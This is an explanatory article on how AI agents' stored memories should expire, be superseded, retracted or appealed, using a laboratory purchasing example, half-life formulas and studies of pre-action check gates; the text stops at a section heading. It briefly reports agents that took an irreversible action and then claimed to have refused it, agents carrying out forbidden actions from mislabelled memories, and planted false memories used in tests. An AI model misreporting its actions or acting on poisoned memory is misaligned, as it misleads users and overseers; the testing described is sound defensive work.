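# Expiry, appeal and retraction for beliefs that persist across an AI agent's tasks

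## What an agent keeps between tasks, and how a stored claim loses authority

An AI agent is a system that takes actions, such as searching, editing files or placing orders, over many steps or tasks. Most agents today consist of a large language model and the software around it. The model itself retains nothing between sessions, because its weights (the numbers set by training) do not change and its context window (the text it can take in at one time) starts afresh with each session. Developers therefore give the agent a store outside the weights, such as a folder of text files or a database, where it can save records during one task and find them in another.

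A note about a price stays the same when the price doubles, and a note copied from a false document looks just like one copied from a true one. An agent that keeps notes between tasks therefore needs some way to stop old claims from guiding its actions. Courts and scientific journals have long had procedures for this, and logicians have a formal theory of giving up beliefs, called belief revision.

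### How an agent writes and reads its store

*Anatomy of Agentic Memory* (2026) puts the mechanism in one formula. Slightly simplified, it is

y ~ f_θ(x ⊕ ψ(M; q))

Here y is the agent's output at a given step, drawn from a model f with weights θ. The agent observes x, M is the store, and q is a query. The function ψ retrieves the records in M that seem to match q, and the software adds them to the model's input next to x. A record that ψ does not retrieve has no effect on that step.

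Agents often write to long-term memory when a task ends. *Towards the Harness of Embodied Agents* (2026) describes robot software that adds a brief line to a file of task notes after each tool result. At the end of the task, the model reads the notes in a single call and turns some of them into lasting entries. The software clears the notes before the next task, so the agent loses any detail that the model left out.

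Agents are just as selective about which memories they read. In an example from Anthropic's developer guide *Memory tool*, a user asks for help with a customer-service ticket. The model lists its memory directory, which holds a file of service guidelines and a file of refund policies, and opens only the guidelines before asking for the details of the ticket. Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, keeps an index of its notes and a separate file for each memory. According to Anthropic, each session starts with the first 200 lines or 25 kilobytes of the index, whichever comes first, and the agent opens the other files only when it needs them. *Towards Agentic Robots* (2026) points out that loading a full history can bury the few details that matter.

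The model that saves a claim also has a partial view. *Memory in the Loop* (2026) tested models that could see only the latest stretch of a conversation and had a tool for saving facts. They read too little from memory and saved too much, because they saved again when they could no longer see their earlier saves.

The writer must also choose what to record before anyone knows what later tasks will need. In *The Value of Memory in Language Agents*, Lin, Zhu and colleagues (2026) calculate the resulting loss for an example in which a product release may go ahead only if an implementation is complete and an audit receipt is valid. Each condition is as likely to hold as not. A planner loses 1/4 for misjudging the implementation, 1/4 for misjudging the receipt and 1/2 for misjudging the release. With no memory, the best plan loses 3/8 on average; with the full history, it loses nothing. If the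 writer recorded only the state of the implementation, the best plan loses 1/4, so the record reduces the loss by 1/8, compared with 3/8 for the full history. A reader that falls back on a default plan whenever either fact is missing gets no benefit from this record and still loses 3/8.

### A purchasing agent and five of its records

Consider an agent that buys supplies for a laboratory. Among the many entries in its store are these:

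| Record | Claim | Origin |
|---|---|---|
| R1 | Supplier S's solvent is pure enough. | A certificate of purity |
| R2 | Protocol P can use any solvent that is pure enough. | The protocol's instructions |
| R3 | Protocol P can use S's solvent. | An inference from R1 and R2 |
| R4 | S missed two deliveries. | Another agent's note |
| R5 | Protocol P worked with S's solvent. | A direct test in the laboratory |

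The right-hand column gives each claim's provenance, meaning who or what it came from, when, and what it was derived from. R3 has recorded links, called dependencies, to R1 and R2, the claims it is based on. R5 also supports R3, independently of the certificate.

Months then pass and nobody looks at the records. S moves its factory, the certificate proves to be a forgery, and S learns of R4 and disputes it. The agent's next task is to order solvent for protocol P. A search of the store may well return only R3, because R3 matches the request best, and the agent would then not see R1 or whatever is now wrong with it.

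### Storing a claim and being entitled to act on it

A record is an entry in a store. A belief, as used here, is a claim that the agent treats as true when it answers or acts. *Agency as a New Organizing Abstraction for Computer Science* (2026) describes agent memory as state that we interpret as the agent's beliefs, among other things, but not every record is a belief, because a model can read a note and disregard it. Anthropic warns that Claude treats its saved notes as context, and that a developer who needs to guarantee that an action is blocked must use another mechanism. A model also treats many claims as true that appear in no record, because it learned them in training.

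*MemTX* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2026) builds the separation into software. A record starts as raw and can advance to tentative, validated, committed and finally action-safe. Three more states (quarantined, superseded and revoked) take it out of ordinary use. In the paper's example, a support agent looks up order 841 and drafts the belief that it qualifies for a refund. The agent can record this belief immediately, but the software blocks the irreversible refund until the belief passes checks on its evidence, its period of validity, conflicts with other records and the standing of the records it came from.

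A record's authority is how far an agent may rely on it when answering or acting, and it varies with the use. In an example from *When Memory Becomes Authority* (Zhan, Guo and colleagues, 2026), a calendar program can attest that Tuesday at three is free, but not that the user wants a meeting then. The paper sorts stored claims into three classes. *Authorized* claims can support a user's facts, preferences and instructions. *Attested* claims record what a trusted source asserted. *Unendorsed* claims may serve as background but cannot justify a protected action unless the user approves. R4, another agent's note, might be reason enough to ask S about its deliveries but not to cancel a contract.

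Agents tend to lose this information when they write memories. Zhan and colleagues prepared 350 pairs of work histories. Both histories in a pair contained the same claim, but in one the user had stated it, and in the other it came from a source that could not authorize its later use, such as a third party's report. Seven language models then turned the histories into memories, each under seven sets of writing instructions. In 48 of the 49 combinations, some memories implied more authority than their source allowed. The remaining combination avoided this only because it recorded none of the unauthorized claims. When action models received such claims without their source, they carried out the forbidden action in 50.3% of cases on average. In a test of the whole process, from writing to action, automatic authority labels cut the rate of forbidden actions from 16.9% to zero, while legitimate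 tasks succeeded about 40% of the time with or without the labels. Whether the labels are sensible depends on the policy behind them. The benchmark counts all evidence from tools as unendorsed, and a laboratory that trusts its own instruments would want a different rule for R5.

A bare sentence in a file is a poor record. The survey *Always-On Agents* (2026) models a record as a value plus seven other fields for information such as authority, scope and provenance. Most systems explicitly represent only the value, and a system that discards the other information cannot reconstruct it later.

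A stored claim's authority also depends on the question being asked. Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *The Right Memory in the Wrong Context*, distinguish relevance, whether a record could answer the question, from admissibility, whether the agent may use it to do so. For example, an agent must not use a patient's old medication times to answer "when do I take it?", but it needs them to answer "how has the timing changed?". A record is admissible if it belongs to the right person or project, policy permits its use and its status fits the question. A record that definitely fails any of these conditions is excluded. If it fails none but at least one is unknown, the verdict is "unresolved". Some of these judgements are hard even for people. On a scale where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the agreement expected by chance, two annotators scored 0.981 on whose record it was, 0.670 on whether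 it was still current and 0.083 on whether policy prohibited its use.

### Four ways to lose authority

A stored claim expires when it loses authority through the passage of time, without any contrary evidence. If R1 is a year old, the agent can reasonably trust it less even if it has learned nothing new about S. Current products handle expiry crudely. Anthropic advises developers to delete memory files that have gone unread for a long time, whether or not their contents are true. Claude Code timestamps its notes but keeps them until the user or the agent edits or deletes them.

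Supersession is the replacement of a record by a newer one on the same question. Suppose S sends a certificate for solvent from the new factory. That certificate replaces R1 for today's orders, but R1 may still explain why the laboratory bought from S last spring. R1's provenance is still good, though provenance alone doesn't establish whether a claim holds now. *TRACE* (2026) gives the example of an authentic booking confirmation that is still traceable to its source after the customer has cancelled the booking.

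Retraction is the withdrawal of a claim because it was wrong or its support failed. Because the certificate was forged, R1 should be retracted. R3 depends on R1, so it is in question too.

An appeal is a challenge that someone must hear and decide under a stated procedure. S's complaint about R4 does not remove the record. If S wins, R4 loses its authority, and the remedy may look the same as a retraction or a correction. An appeal differs from the other three because an outsider can start it and is owed a decision. The agent can carry out the others internally without S knowing.

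### A claim that went stale and a claim that was never true

Gu (2026), in *From Model Scaling to System Scaling*, gives the example of a coding agent's note about which file defines a function. The note was correct until a programmer reorganized the code. Records that were correct when written but have since become false are stale. A note that named the wrong file from the start would look the same and mislead the agent in the same way.

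Whether a claim became false or was always false determines which past work the agent can still trust. If S's solvent was pure until the factory moved, the experiments from before the move are sound and the agent only needs to change its future orders. If the solvent was never pure, every experiment that used it is suspect. An error at the source also casts doubt on other claims from that source, since whoever supplied one forged certificate may have supplied others, whereas a factory's move gives no reason to doubt anyone's honesty.

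Supersession can follow from either cause, so the label "replaced" doesn't show which one applied. *When Stale Constraints Go Unchecked* (Nakayashiki, 2026) tested agents on both. In one scenario, a corrected measurement supersedes a stored warning against a discount. In the other, two later quarters of delivery data supersede a warning about an unreliable vendor. The vendor's early failures remain true, but the advice someone based on them no longer holds. The same distinction applies to R4. "S missed two deliveries" stays true if it was ever true, but the inference from it to "S is unreliable" can go stale.

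That step from past to present is itself an inference. The philosopher John Pollock's *Defeasible Reasoning* illustrates it with two clock towers. You read 2:45 on one, turn round, read 2:45 on the other and report that they agree. This assumes that the first clock did not jump ahead while your back was turned. Pollock calls the assumption *temporal projection*. It is reasonable to believe that something is still true if it was true earlier, until there is reason to think otherwise. An agent that opens R1 and places an order makes the same assumption over a gap of months.

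### Rebutting and undercutting defeaters

Reasoning of this sort is *defeasible*, which means that new information can require a reasoner to give up the conclusion while still accepting the premises. H. L. A. Hart brought the term from law into philosophy in a 1948 essay. Pollock calls the new information a defeater and distinguishes two kinds.

A *rebutting* defeater is a reason to think the conclusion false. Suppose an observer who has seen only white swans infers that all swans are white, and Herbert, an ornithologist, then says that some are not. An *undercutting* defeater attacks the link between the evidence and the conclusion. If Simon, whom the observer trusts, says that Herbert is incompetent, that is no reason to think Herbert is wrong about swans, since he may be right by accident, but his statement is no longer evidence. Pollock (1994), in *Justification and Defeat*, gives a similar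 example from perception. A thing that looks red is probably red, but learning that a red lamp is shining on it defeats that inference, even though the thing may still be red.

The forged certificate is an undercutting defeater. It shows that the evidence for R1 was worthless, but leaves open whether the solvent is pure. A laboratory analysis that found the solvent contaminated would rebut R1. An agent that confuses the two will replace "S's solvent is pure enough" with "S's solvent is impure", for which it has no evidence.

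On Pollock's account, a conclusion stands as long as at least one undefeated argument supports it. R3 had two such arguments, one through R1 and R2 and the other through R5. The forgery defeats the first but does not affect the direct test behind the second. The agent should therefore withdraw R1 but may keep R3, supported by R5 alone.

The factory's move undercuts the inference from the solvent's past purity to its present purity. This affects both the certificate and the test, because the bottle the laboratory tested came from the old site. The move is not evidence that the solvent has become impure, and R3 is still a fair account of the solvent the laboratory used to buy. But without a new test, neither the certificate nor the earlier test is good enough evidence about the solvent the laboratory would receive tomorrow.

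S's challenge to R4 could take either form. Signed delivery receipts would rebut the note. Proof that the other agent had been reading a different supplier's orders would undercut it, but would leave open whether S delivered on time. A bare denial would be weak evidence because S has an interest in the outcome. The laboratory may need solvent before anyone has ruled on the dispute. Pollock argues that when the evidence on both sides is equally good, a reasoner should withhold belief and then decide separately what to do. Someone choosing between two equally good picnic sites can pick at random, but a doctor who finds two diseases equally likely should hold off treating either if the wrong treatment could do grave harm. The agent can therefore leave R4 undecided and still order a small quantity from S, provided that a late bottle would do the laboratory little harm.

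## Expiry: how age should reduce trust in a stored claim

R1, the record that supplier S's solvent is pure enough, deserves less trust after several months than on the day the agent saved it. How much less depends mainly on how often facts of that kind change.

### A half-life for facts

The usual model comes from radioactive decay. If a kind of fact has half-life h, the chance that one such fact is still unchanged after t days is

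P(unchanged) = 2^(−t/h)

Suppose facts about suppliers' products have a half-life of 90 days. The chance that such a fact is unchanged is then 79% after 30 days, 50% after 90 and 6% after a year. These figures assume that a fact is equally likely to change on any day, however long it has already lasted. The daily rate of change, λ, is ln 2/h, where h is the half-life in days. For h = 90, λ is about 0.0077, or one change every 130 days on average.

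A conclusion drawn from several facts ages faster than any of them, because a change in any one can undermine it. If the facts change independently, their rates add up, so a conclusion from two facts with 90-day half-lives has a half-life of 45 days. R3 (protocol P can use S's solvent) follows from R1 together with R2, the protocol's instructions. If R2 has a half-life of ten years, that argument for R3 has a half-life of 88 days. R3's age also runs from the date of its evidence. If an agent infers R3 today from a certificate 60 days old, the premise has only a 63% chance of being unchanged, and dating R3 today would hide that.

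### Why an old claim becomes unknown and not false

A claim can still be true after a change. S may have moved its factory and gone on making pure solvent. Let p₀ be the chance that the claim was right when the agent wrote it, and let b be the base rate, the chance that a claim of this kind is true when the agent has no record to go on. With probability 2^(−t/h) nothing has changed, and the chance is still p₀. Otherwise the old record no longer helps, and the chance is b. Together these give

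P(true) = b + (p₀ − b) · 2^(−t/h)

Say the agent was 95% sure of R1 at the start, and 70% of comparable suppliers sell solvent that is pure enough. Its confidence should fall to 82.5% after 90 days and 71.5% after a year, but never below 70%. Age works like an undercutting defeater rather than a rebutting one, because it weakens the agent's evidence for R1 without being evidence against it. If the agent multiplied 95% by 2^(−t/h) instead, its confidence would be down to 6% after a year, and it would be 94% sure that the solvent was impure without having learned anything about it.

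For some claims the base rate is close to zero. For example, if a supplier has changed its telephone number, the old number is almost certainly wrong. The agent doesn't know the new number, so it should answer "unknown" when asked for it.

### How long a record should last

An agent can turn a claim's half-life, h, into a lifetime by choosing the lowest chance it will accept that the fact has not changed. If that chance is q, the lifetime is h · log₂(1/q). At q = 80%, the lifetime is 0.32h, which is 29 days for a half-life of 90 days and 1,175 days for a half-life of 3,650 days. At q = 95%, the lifetimes are about 7 days and 270 days.

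The agent can also renew a record by checking it. Suppose that a check costs c, that relying on a false record costs d a day, and that the agent checks every T days. The checks then cost c/T a day. The fact changes within an interval with probability of about λT, and on average the change comes halfway through, so the agent relies on a false record for the remaining T/2 days. The expected loss is dλT²/2 per interval, or dλT/2 per day, and the total is

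cost per day ≈ c/T + dλT/2

A longer interval lowers the first term and raises the second. The cost is lowest where the derivative, −c/T² + dλ/2, equals zero, which gives

T = √(2c/(dλ))

With c = 1, d = 0.5 and h = 90, the formula gives a best interval of about 23 days. The exact answer is 24 days, because the formula slightly overstates the time spent on a false record. The formula takes a square root, so rough estimates are good enough. An agent that estimates d at a quarter of its real value will wait only twice as long as it should.

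If h = 3,650 and the other values stay the same, the interval is 145 days, although the 80% rule would let the agent wait 1,175 days. The loss from a check equals the loss from only two days of relying on a false record, so checking is worthwhile while the record is still 97% likely to be unchanged. If the loss from a check exceeds d/λ, which is about 65 for h = 90, no schedule of checks is worthwhile, and the agent must either rely on the record unchecked or do without it.

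This calculation assumes that the agent relies on the record every day. If it uses the record twice a year, most scheduled checks are wasted, and it does better to check just before an action that needs the record.

### Half-lives for different kinds of fact

The half-lives so far are invented, but *Not All Memories Age the Same* (Karhade, 2026) estimates them from data with survival analysis, the statistics of how long things last. A stored value's life ends when a meaningfully different value replaces it. A new observation of the same value counts as confirmation, and a value not yet replaced counts as having lasted at least until now. The model uses the frequency of observations and the amount of change between them to predict how long a value will last. It also adjusts for the setting, since a blood pressure reading may stay valid for hours in intensive care but for months in an outpatient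 clinic.

Karhade tested the method on 107 Wikipedia articles and 1,163 patient records. A single decay rate for every kind of fact performed 18 times worse than ignoring age, while rates fitted to each kind recovered the loss and improved precision. The patient records came from Synthea, a simulator, so their patterns partly reflect the rules its programmers wrote. Even so, the result is a reason not to assume that adding one half-life to a store will help.

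The data also conflict with the assumption of a constant rate of change. In every group of Wikipedia facts and every group of patient facts except chemotherapy drugs (nine of ten), values that had lasted a long time were less likely to change. Karhade therefore uses a more general curve, the Weibull distribution, in which the chance that a value is still unchanged at age t is exp(−(t/τ)^κ). The parameter τ sets the timescale, and κ = 1 gives the ordinary half-life model. When κ is below 1, the risk of change falls with age.

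The difference can be large. With κ = 0.5 and the half-way point still at 90 days, the 80% lifetime of a new record drops from 29 days to 9. But if the agent confirms at day 360 that the fact has never changed, the fact has an 85% chance of lasting another 90 days, against 50% under the simple model. In this case, an agent should check new records soon and leave longer gaps after each confirmation. The 85% figure does not apply to a record that nobody has checked for 360 days, which has only a 25% chance of being unchanged.

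Other designers assign the rates by hand. *Incident Memory* (2026), a system that helps agents deal with software failures, has separate half-lives for structural, behavioral, contextual and ephemeral facts. "The orders table is partitioned by date" is structural, and "the deployment pipeline is frozen until Friday" is ephemeral. In its controlled tests, the system returned no stale facts, whereas systems without a time filter returned 20 to 40% stale facts as the store grew. A real store would be harder, because someone has to put each fact in the right class. The deployment freeze doesn't really need a half-life, since its text gives the day it ends. A record with a stated end date should expire on that date.

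Hand-picked decay rates can be far too fast. *Fortunate Recall* (2026), a memory system for conversations, gives facts about a user's identity a half-life of 19 days, health 12 days and logistics 4 days. After six months, an identity fact keeps 0.2% of its weight and a health fact less than 0.01%. These rates may be reasonable for ranking what to mention in conversation, but it would be dangerous to use them to estimate whether a user still has an allergy.

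### Fixed half-lives, renewal by use and renewal by confirmation

*Springdrift* (Brady, 2026) describes an agent that runs continuously and gives every stored fact a default half-life of 30 days. After t days, the confidence in a fact is c₀ · 2^(−t/30), where c₀ is the confidence when the fact was stored. The software calculates this when the agent reads the fact and never alters the stored value, so an operator can change the half-life later and still see what the agent originally recorded. Because the confidence decays towards zero, it makes sense as a weight but not as a probability that the fact is true. Brady deployed a single agent for 23 days, less than one half-life, so the deployment can't show how the rule treats old facts.

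Some systems renew a record whenever the agent uses it. In *NeuSymMS* (2026), a background job deactivates a short-term fact that is more than 24 hours old if the agent has never accessed it, and three accesses promote a fact to long-term storage. Gu reports that Claude Code and OpenClaw, an open-source personal assistant, also infer trust from access patterns. Frequent use is a fair sign that a record is useful, but it is poor evidence that the record is true, because an agent can read a wrong price three times without checking it.

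*Zengram-Lite* (Zhang, 2026) tracks each fact's importance separately from its confidence. Importance decays with a half-life, while confidence rises when the application confirms the fact and falls when it contradicts it. Old facts can therefore become less prominent without becoming less credible. But an unchecked fact keeps its original confidence however old it gets, which suits a date of birth better than a price, which can change.

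GitHub's coding assistant, Copilot, combines a timer with confirmation. GitHub (2026) gives the example of an agent that learns that three files must all state the same version number, and saves this fact with a reason and citations to the exact lines. GitHub considered a separate service to clean the store, but it would have been expensive, and agents would still have had to reconcile records with the code when they read them. Copilot therefore instructs an agent to open the cited lines before it applies a memory. If the code contradicts the memory, the agent should save a corrected version. If the code supports it and the memory is useful, the agent should save it again, which refreshes its date.

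The timer has become more lenient. According to GitHub's launch notice (2026), memories expired automatically after 28 days. GitHub's current documentation applies this limit to unused entries, and the timer may restart when Copilot validates and uses an entry. By the 80% standard, 28 days suits facts with a half-life of about 87 days. Many build commands stay valid much longer, but an agent that uses one regularly can keep renewing its entry.

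GitHub tested the checks by planting false memories that contradicted the code and cited irrelevant or nonexistent lines. The agents consistently noticed and corrected them, but a false memory with a plausible citation would be harder to catch. In trials, developers merged 90% of the coding agent's pull requests (proposed changes) when it had memory, up from 83% without it. That increase reflects the whole memory system, so it doesn't show how much the timer or the checks contributed. Copilot also stores users' preferences. The timer matters more for these, because Copilot can't look them up in the code and has to judge for itself whether they still apply.

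### Expiry as insurance against missing notices

The agent needs timers because its sources may not tell it about every change. S has no duty to tell the laboratory that it has moved, and a message that S does send may get lost. Expiry requires a little regular effort to recheck records, most of which are still right, but it ensures that a missed notice can mislead the agent only until the next check.

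Computer scientists worked this out for shared files in the 1980s. A computer that keeps a local copy of a file from a central server has to know whether its copy is current. Gray and Cheriton (1989), in *Leases*, proposed that the server grant a lease with each copy. During the lease, which might last ten seconds, the server lets no one change the file without the holder's approval. The holder can use its copy without checking with the server until the lease expires, and must check again after that. If the holder has crashed when someone wants to change the file, the server waits for the lease to expire and then makes the change.

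The alternatives were worse. An early version of the Andrew file system checked with the server every time a program opened a file, and these checks overloaded the server as the system grew. In the later version, the server notified computers when a file changed. If a notification could not reach a computer, the change went ahead anyway, and that computer could keep using stale data. Polling every ten minutes limited how long this could last.

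Short leases added little to the server's load. If a computer reads a file R times a second, a lease of t seconds covers the read that obtained it and about Rt more, so the server handles roughly one request for every 1 + Rt reads. In Gray and Cheriton's measurements R was 0.864, and a ten-second lease cut the checking traffic to a tenth. For files that only one computer used, the server's total load was only 4.5% higher than with leases that never expired. Gray and Cheriton also suggested different terms for different files, down to zero for a file that many people keep changing. For system files, which everyone reads but few people change, the server could renew the leases on whole directories with a single broadcast.

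An agent's records rarely come with a promise like that. They are more like entries in the internet's Domain Name System, which have a time limit for how long computers should keep an address, although the address can change before then. Even before a record expires, the agent can only assume that it is probably still correct.

Web security has moved towards shorter certificate lifetimes because revocation notices proved unreliable. When a browser connects to a site, the site presents a certificate in which a certificate authority vouches that a cryptographic key belongs to that domain name. If the key leaks, the authority can revoke the certificate, but this protects users only if their browsers learn of it. CA/Browser Forum's *Ballot SC081v3* (2025) argues that a certificate describes the facts on the day of issue and becomes less reliable from then on. It adds that revocation depends on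 several parties acting in time, whereas browsers enforce expiry dates very reliably. The Forum, a body of certificate authorities and browser makers, passed the ballot in April 2025 with no votes against and five abstentions.

The ballot lowers the maximum lifetime of a certificate from 398 days to 47 in three steps: 200 days from March 15, 2026, 100 days from March 15, 2027 and 47 days from March 15, 2029 (Davidson, 2025, *TLS Certificate Lifetimes Will Officially Reduce to 47 Days*). Older certificates keep their original terms, according to Stanford University. In *Certificate Lifetime Rationale and Plans*, Let's Encrypt promises a maximum of 45 days by February 2028, and it already offers six-day certificates. ISRG, the nonprofit that runs Let's Encrypt, admits in *We Issued Our First Six Day Cert* that revocation "doesn't work very well" and omits the addresses for checking revocation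 from the six-day certificates. It advises sites to renew these every two to three days, so that they have time to retry if a renewal fails. An agent could likewise start rechecking a record well before its lifetime ends, so that it can try again if the source is unavailable.

The Forum's ballot also cuts how long an authority may reuse its check that a customer controls a domain, from 398 days to 10. Without this limit, an authority could keep issuing new certificates based on an old check. Agents need the same rule, because saving a note again does not make its evidence newer. In *Memory in the Loop*, some models re-saved facts they could no longer see, which would have restarted any timer that ran from the latest save.

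### Old truths and fresh errors

Deleting claims once they reach a set age may remove some that are still true while keeping newer ones that are false. Karhade gives the example of a melanoma patient whose doctors consult the record in March 2025. The record contains a gene mutation documented in 2021 and a 2023 scan finding that the disease's progress has since contradicted. The mutation is still present and matters for treatment, but if all claims decay at the same rate, it loses more weight than the false scan finding. With a 30-day half-life, the mutation would keep less than a trillionth of its original weight.

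Much of this damage is avoidable. With a half-life of ten years, the mutation record would keep 76% of its weight after four years, and with a decay rate fitted to mutations it would keep more. An agent can also stop relying on an expired record without deleting it, as Brady's design allows, and check it when the question next comes up. Renewal by use is riskier for this kind of record, because doctors may record a mutation once and not need it again for years. A rule that deletes unused entries after 28 days would remove it long before then.

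The complaint about fresh errors is harder to answer, because a half-life measures only what happens after the agent writes a record. Suppose that 10% of records are wrong from the start and the rest have a half-life of 90 days. Original errors will outnumber stale facts for the first 15 days. With a half-life of ten years, they will outnumber them for about 620 days. Decay can even favour the errors. When two facts in Springdrift answer the same question, the software keeps the one with higher confidence. If it compares the decayed values, a guess saved today at 0.5 will outrank a fact saved a month ago at 0.95, which has fallen to 0.475.

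Renewal catches an original error only if the new check is better than the old one. When Wilson (2025) opened the Forum's debate on shorter lifetimes in *Discussion Period Begins*, Dimitris Zacharopoulos of HARICA, a Greek certificate authority, replied that repeating a faulty check every few weeks does not repair it. He also argued that the interval should depend on how often the facts change. People seldom change their names, so passports last five to ten years. He suggested watching for the few domains that change owners instead of rechecking every domain. HARICA supported a limit of 100 days in that discussion, though it later voted for the final ballot.

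An agent that renews R1 by rereading the forged certificate will renew it every time, whether it checks every 23 days or every day. A new laboratory analysis could detect impure solvent, and a call to the certificate's supposed issuer could expose the forgery. When a certificate authority discovers a faulty validation, the Forum's rules require it to revoke the affected certificates without waiting for them to expire. Likewise, an agent that learns of the forgery has no reason to wait for R1 to expire.

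## When to check a stored claim before acting on it

A record's age helps an agent estimate the chance that the record is wrong, but whether that chance justifies a check depends on what the agent is about to do. *When Is a Memory Safe Enough to Act On?* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a shipping address that a user supplied sixty days ago. No other record contradicts it, and its recorded confidence is 0.72. If the agent is about to send routine printed papers, a check would be more trouble than a mistake, so the agent should send them without checking. If it is about to send a valuable parcel, it should confirm the address first, and it should not send the parcel if it can't. The store holds the same information in both cases, so a score based only on the record would be the same in both and could not show which one needs a check.

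### Proceed, check or decline

Suppose there is a 20% chance that the address is wrong. The delay and inconvenience of not sending amount to a loss of 10, and a check amounts to a loss of 1. The check gives the right answer 95% of the time, whether the address is right or wrong. Let L be the loss from sending something to a wrong address.

Sending without a check costs 0.2L on average. If the agent checks, the result confirms the address with probability 0.8 × 0.95 + 0.2 × 0.05 = 0.77, and the chance of an error drops to 1.3% (0.01/0.77). With probability 0.23 the result contradicts the address, and the chance of an error rises to 83% (0.19/0.23). An agent that sends after a confirmation and declines after a contradiction has an average cost of

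1 + 0.01L + 0.23 × 10 = 3.3 + 0.01L

The terms on the left are the cost of the check, the loss when the check misses a wrong address, and the cost of declining. Their total is less than 0.2L when L is above about 17, and less than 10 when L is below 670. The agent should therefore send without checking if L is below about 17, check if L is between about 17 and 670, and decline without checking if L is above 670.

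| Loss from a wrong address | Send now | Check first | Decline | Best choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 2 | 3 | 10 | Send |
| 100 | 20 | 4.3 | 10 | Check |
| 1,000 | 200 | 11 | 10 | Decline |

When L is 10, the expected loss from sending is only 8.3 even after the check contradicts the address. That is less than the loss from declining, so the agent would send the papers whatever the result. When L is 1,000, the expected loss from sending is 13 even after the check confirms the address, so the agent would decline whatever the result. In both cases the check would add 1 to the agent's loss and leave its decision unchanged. A check has value only if some result would change what the agent does, a principle that Ronald Howard set out for decisions in general in 1966.

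Wang and colleagues prove that a check never gets a positive score if it is scored by how much it reduces the expected loss from sending. With L at 100, that expected loss is 20 before the check. Afterwards it is 1.3 with probability 0.77 or 82.6 with probability 0.23, which still averages 20, because looking up an address does not correct it. The check helps because the agent can decline to send after a contradiction, taking a loss of 10 instead of an expected loss of 82.6.

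The upper limit of 670 exists because the check sometimes misses an error. The limit rises to 3,470 with a check that is right 99% of the time, and there is no limit with a perfect check that costs less than 8. An agent with a very valuable parcel should therefore look for a better check before it gives up. If the address is so old that it is as likely to be wrong as right, the original check is worthwhile only for losses between about 13 and 160.

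When an action depends on several records, checking any one of them can look useless. Suppose a parcel worth 100 will be lost if either the address or the recipient's name is wrong, and declining to send it costs 10. Each record has an independent 20% chance of being wrong, and a perfect check of either costs 1. Confirming only one still leaves an expected loss of 20 from sending, so the agent would decline. If it checks one record and then, if that is right, the other, it can send the parcel 64% of the time. The average cost is then 5.4 (1.8 for checks and 3.6 for declining), compared with 10 for declining at once.

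### AMV-Guard: a gate before the action

Models don't make these trade-offs reliably. In *Calibrate-Then-Act* (2026), agents that had to weigh the effort of gathering information against the risk of error did not behave optimally even in simple settings. *AgentAbstain* (2026) describes agents that took an irreversible action and then claimed to have refused it.

Wang and colleagues use separate software, AMV-Guard, to decide when to check a stored claim. It intercepts each proposed action that would change something outside the agent. A language model and a set of rules about the agent's tools each propose claims that must be true for the action to be correct and permitted. AMV-Guard then estimates the chance that each relevant record is wrong, using its age, its source, any supporting or conflicting records and the model's own confidence. It combines these chances with the losses from different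 failures, such as contacting the wrong person or violating a policy.

AMV-Guard runs the check with the highest net value, updates its estimates and repeats. If no single check is worthwhile, it looks for a pair that is. It approves the action only if the remaining risk is low enough, and otherwise declines it. If a check makes it at least 95% likely that a necessary claim is false, AMV-Guard returns the evidence to the agent, which can propose a different action.

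The main test used ToolSandbox, a simulated set of phone tools for tasks such as sending messages and changing settings. The researchers altered the simulated world after the agent saved its memories, so two-thirds of the actions it first proposed were harmful. The table compares AMV-Guard with three simpler policies.

| Policy | Cases in which a harmful action passed | Average cost of checks | Cases with an approved action | Tasks completed |
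|---|---|---|---|---|
| No gate | 66.7% | 0 | 100% | 68.2% |
| Check everything | 23.7% | 1.98 | 62.7% | 74.6% |
| Choose checks in advance | 0% | 1.84 | 38.8% | 72.3% |
| AMV-Guard | 0% | 1.22 | 44.2% | 73.9% |

AMV-Guard approved an action in only 44% of cases, but it blocked no safe proposals. Safe proposals made up 33% of cases, and the other 11% were corrected actions that the agent proposed after a check. In 24% of cases, AMV-Guard declined and the agent did nothing. In the remaining 32%, the agent ended the task without acting after seeing the new evidence. Checking everything was less safe because that policy did not limit the risk that remained after unreliable checks.

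When the researchers replaced the estimates of error with the model's stated confidence, the gate approved 99% of the first proposals, including nearly all the harmful ones. AMV-Guard also cannot check a claim that it fails to identify. In a separate test with unfamiliar tools, unfamiliar subject areas or loosely worded requests, harmful actions passed in 8 to 15% of cases. Mistakes unrelated to memory, such as errors in planning or in understanding the request, can also get through. With these included, 7% of ToolSandbox episodes still ended in harm.

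The results were weaker in AppWorld, a simulated world of everyday apps, where the researchers transferred only the decision rule and not the method for identifying claims. Harmful actions passed in 8% of cases, down from 19% without a gate. But AMV-Guard also blocked 29% of the safe proposals, and task completion fell from 35.5% to 28%. It approved an action in 57% of cases. These figures are imprecise because there were only 100 tasks, each tested with fresh and stale memories.

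AMV-Guard also depends on the losses its designers assign. In one experiment, only the size of the loss changed, while the action and the records stayed the same. The gate checked 0% of low-loss cases, 16% of medium-loss cases and 63% of high-loss cases. It let harmful actions through 64% of the time at the medium level and never at the high level. If designers set a loss too low, the gate will frequently let harm through because the assigned loss is too small to justify a check.

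### Acting only if every plausible situation is safe

*SafeCommit* (Akewar and Ranjan, 2026) proposes that an agent list the situations its evidence leaves plausible and act only if the action is safe in all of them. Otherwise, the agent looks for a harmless check that would rule out the dangerous situations, and declines to act if it can't find one. This rule does not weigh the probability of an error against the harm it would cause.

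In one example, an agent has to delete temporary files and email a completion note. Its memory contains the location of a disposable folder and the address of an approved recipient. Both entries may be right, but the folder may now hold shared results, or an attacker may have planted the address. The agent can check who owns the folder and whether it is a link to another location, and it can look up the recipient in a directory. Asking the user "are you sure?" might not settle either question.

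If SafeCommit's list of candidate situations omits the true one at most 5% of the time, the agent takes an unsafe action at most 5% of the time. In a simulation, an agent that acted on the most plausible situation did something unsafe in 41.2% of episodes. SafeCommit reduced this to 2.6%, with an average of 0.55 checks per episode. Without checks, it was just as safe but declined to act 52.8% of the time. The simulation always included the true situation among the candidates, but a real agent's list may omit it.

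Under this rule, the size of a loss matters only through the definition of "safe". If losing an envelope counts as unsafe, the agent will confirm the address even when the envelope holds only routine papers. The rule is therefore better suited to actions such as deleting shared files, where nobody wants to weigh a small chance of disaster against the effort of a check.

### Which records agents check when they can check only a few

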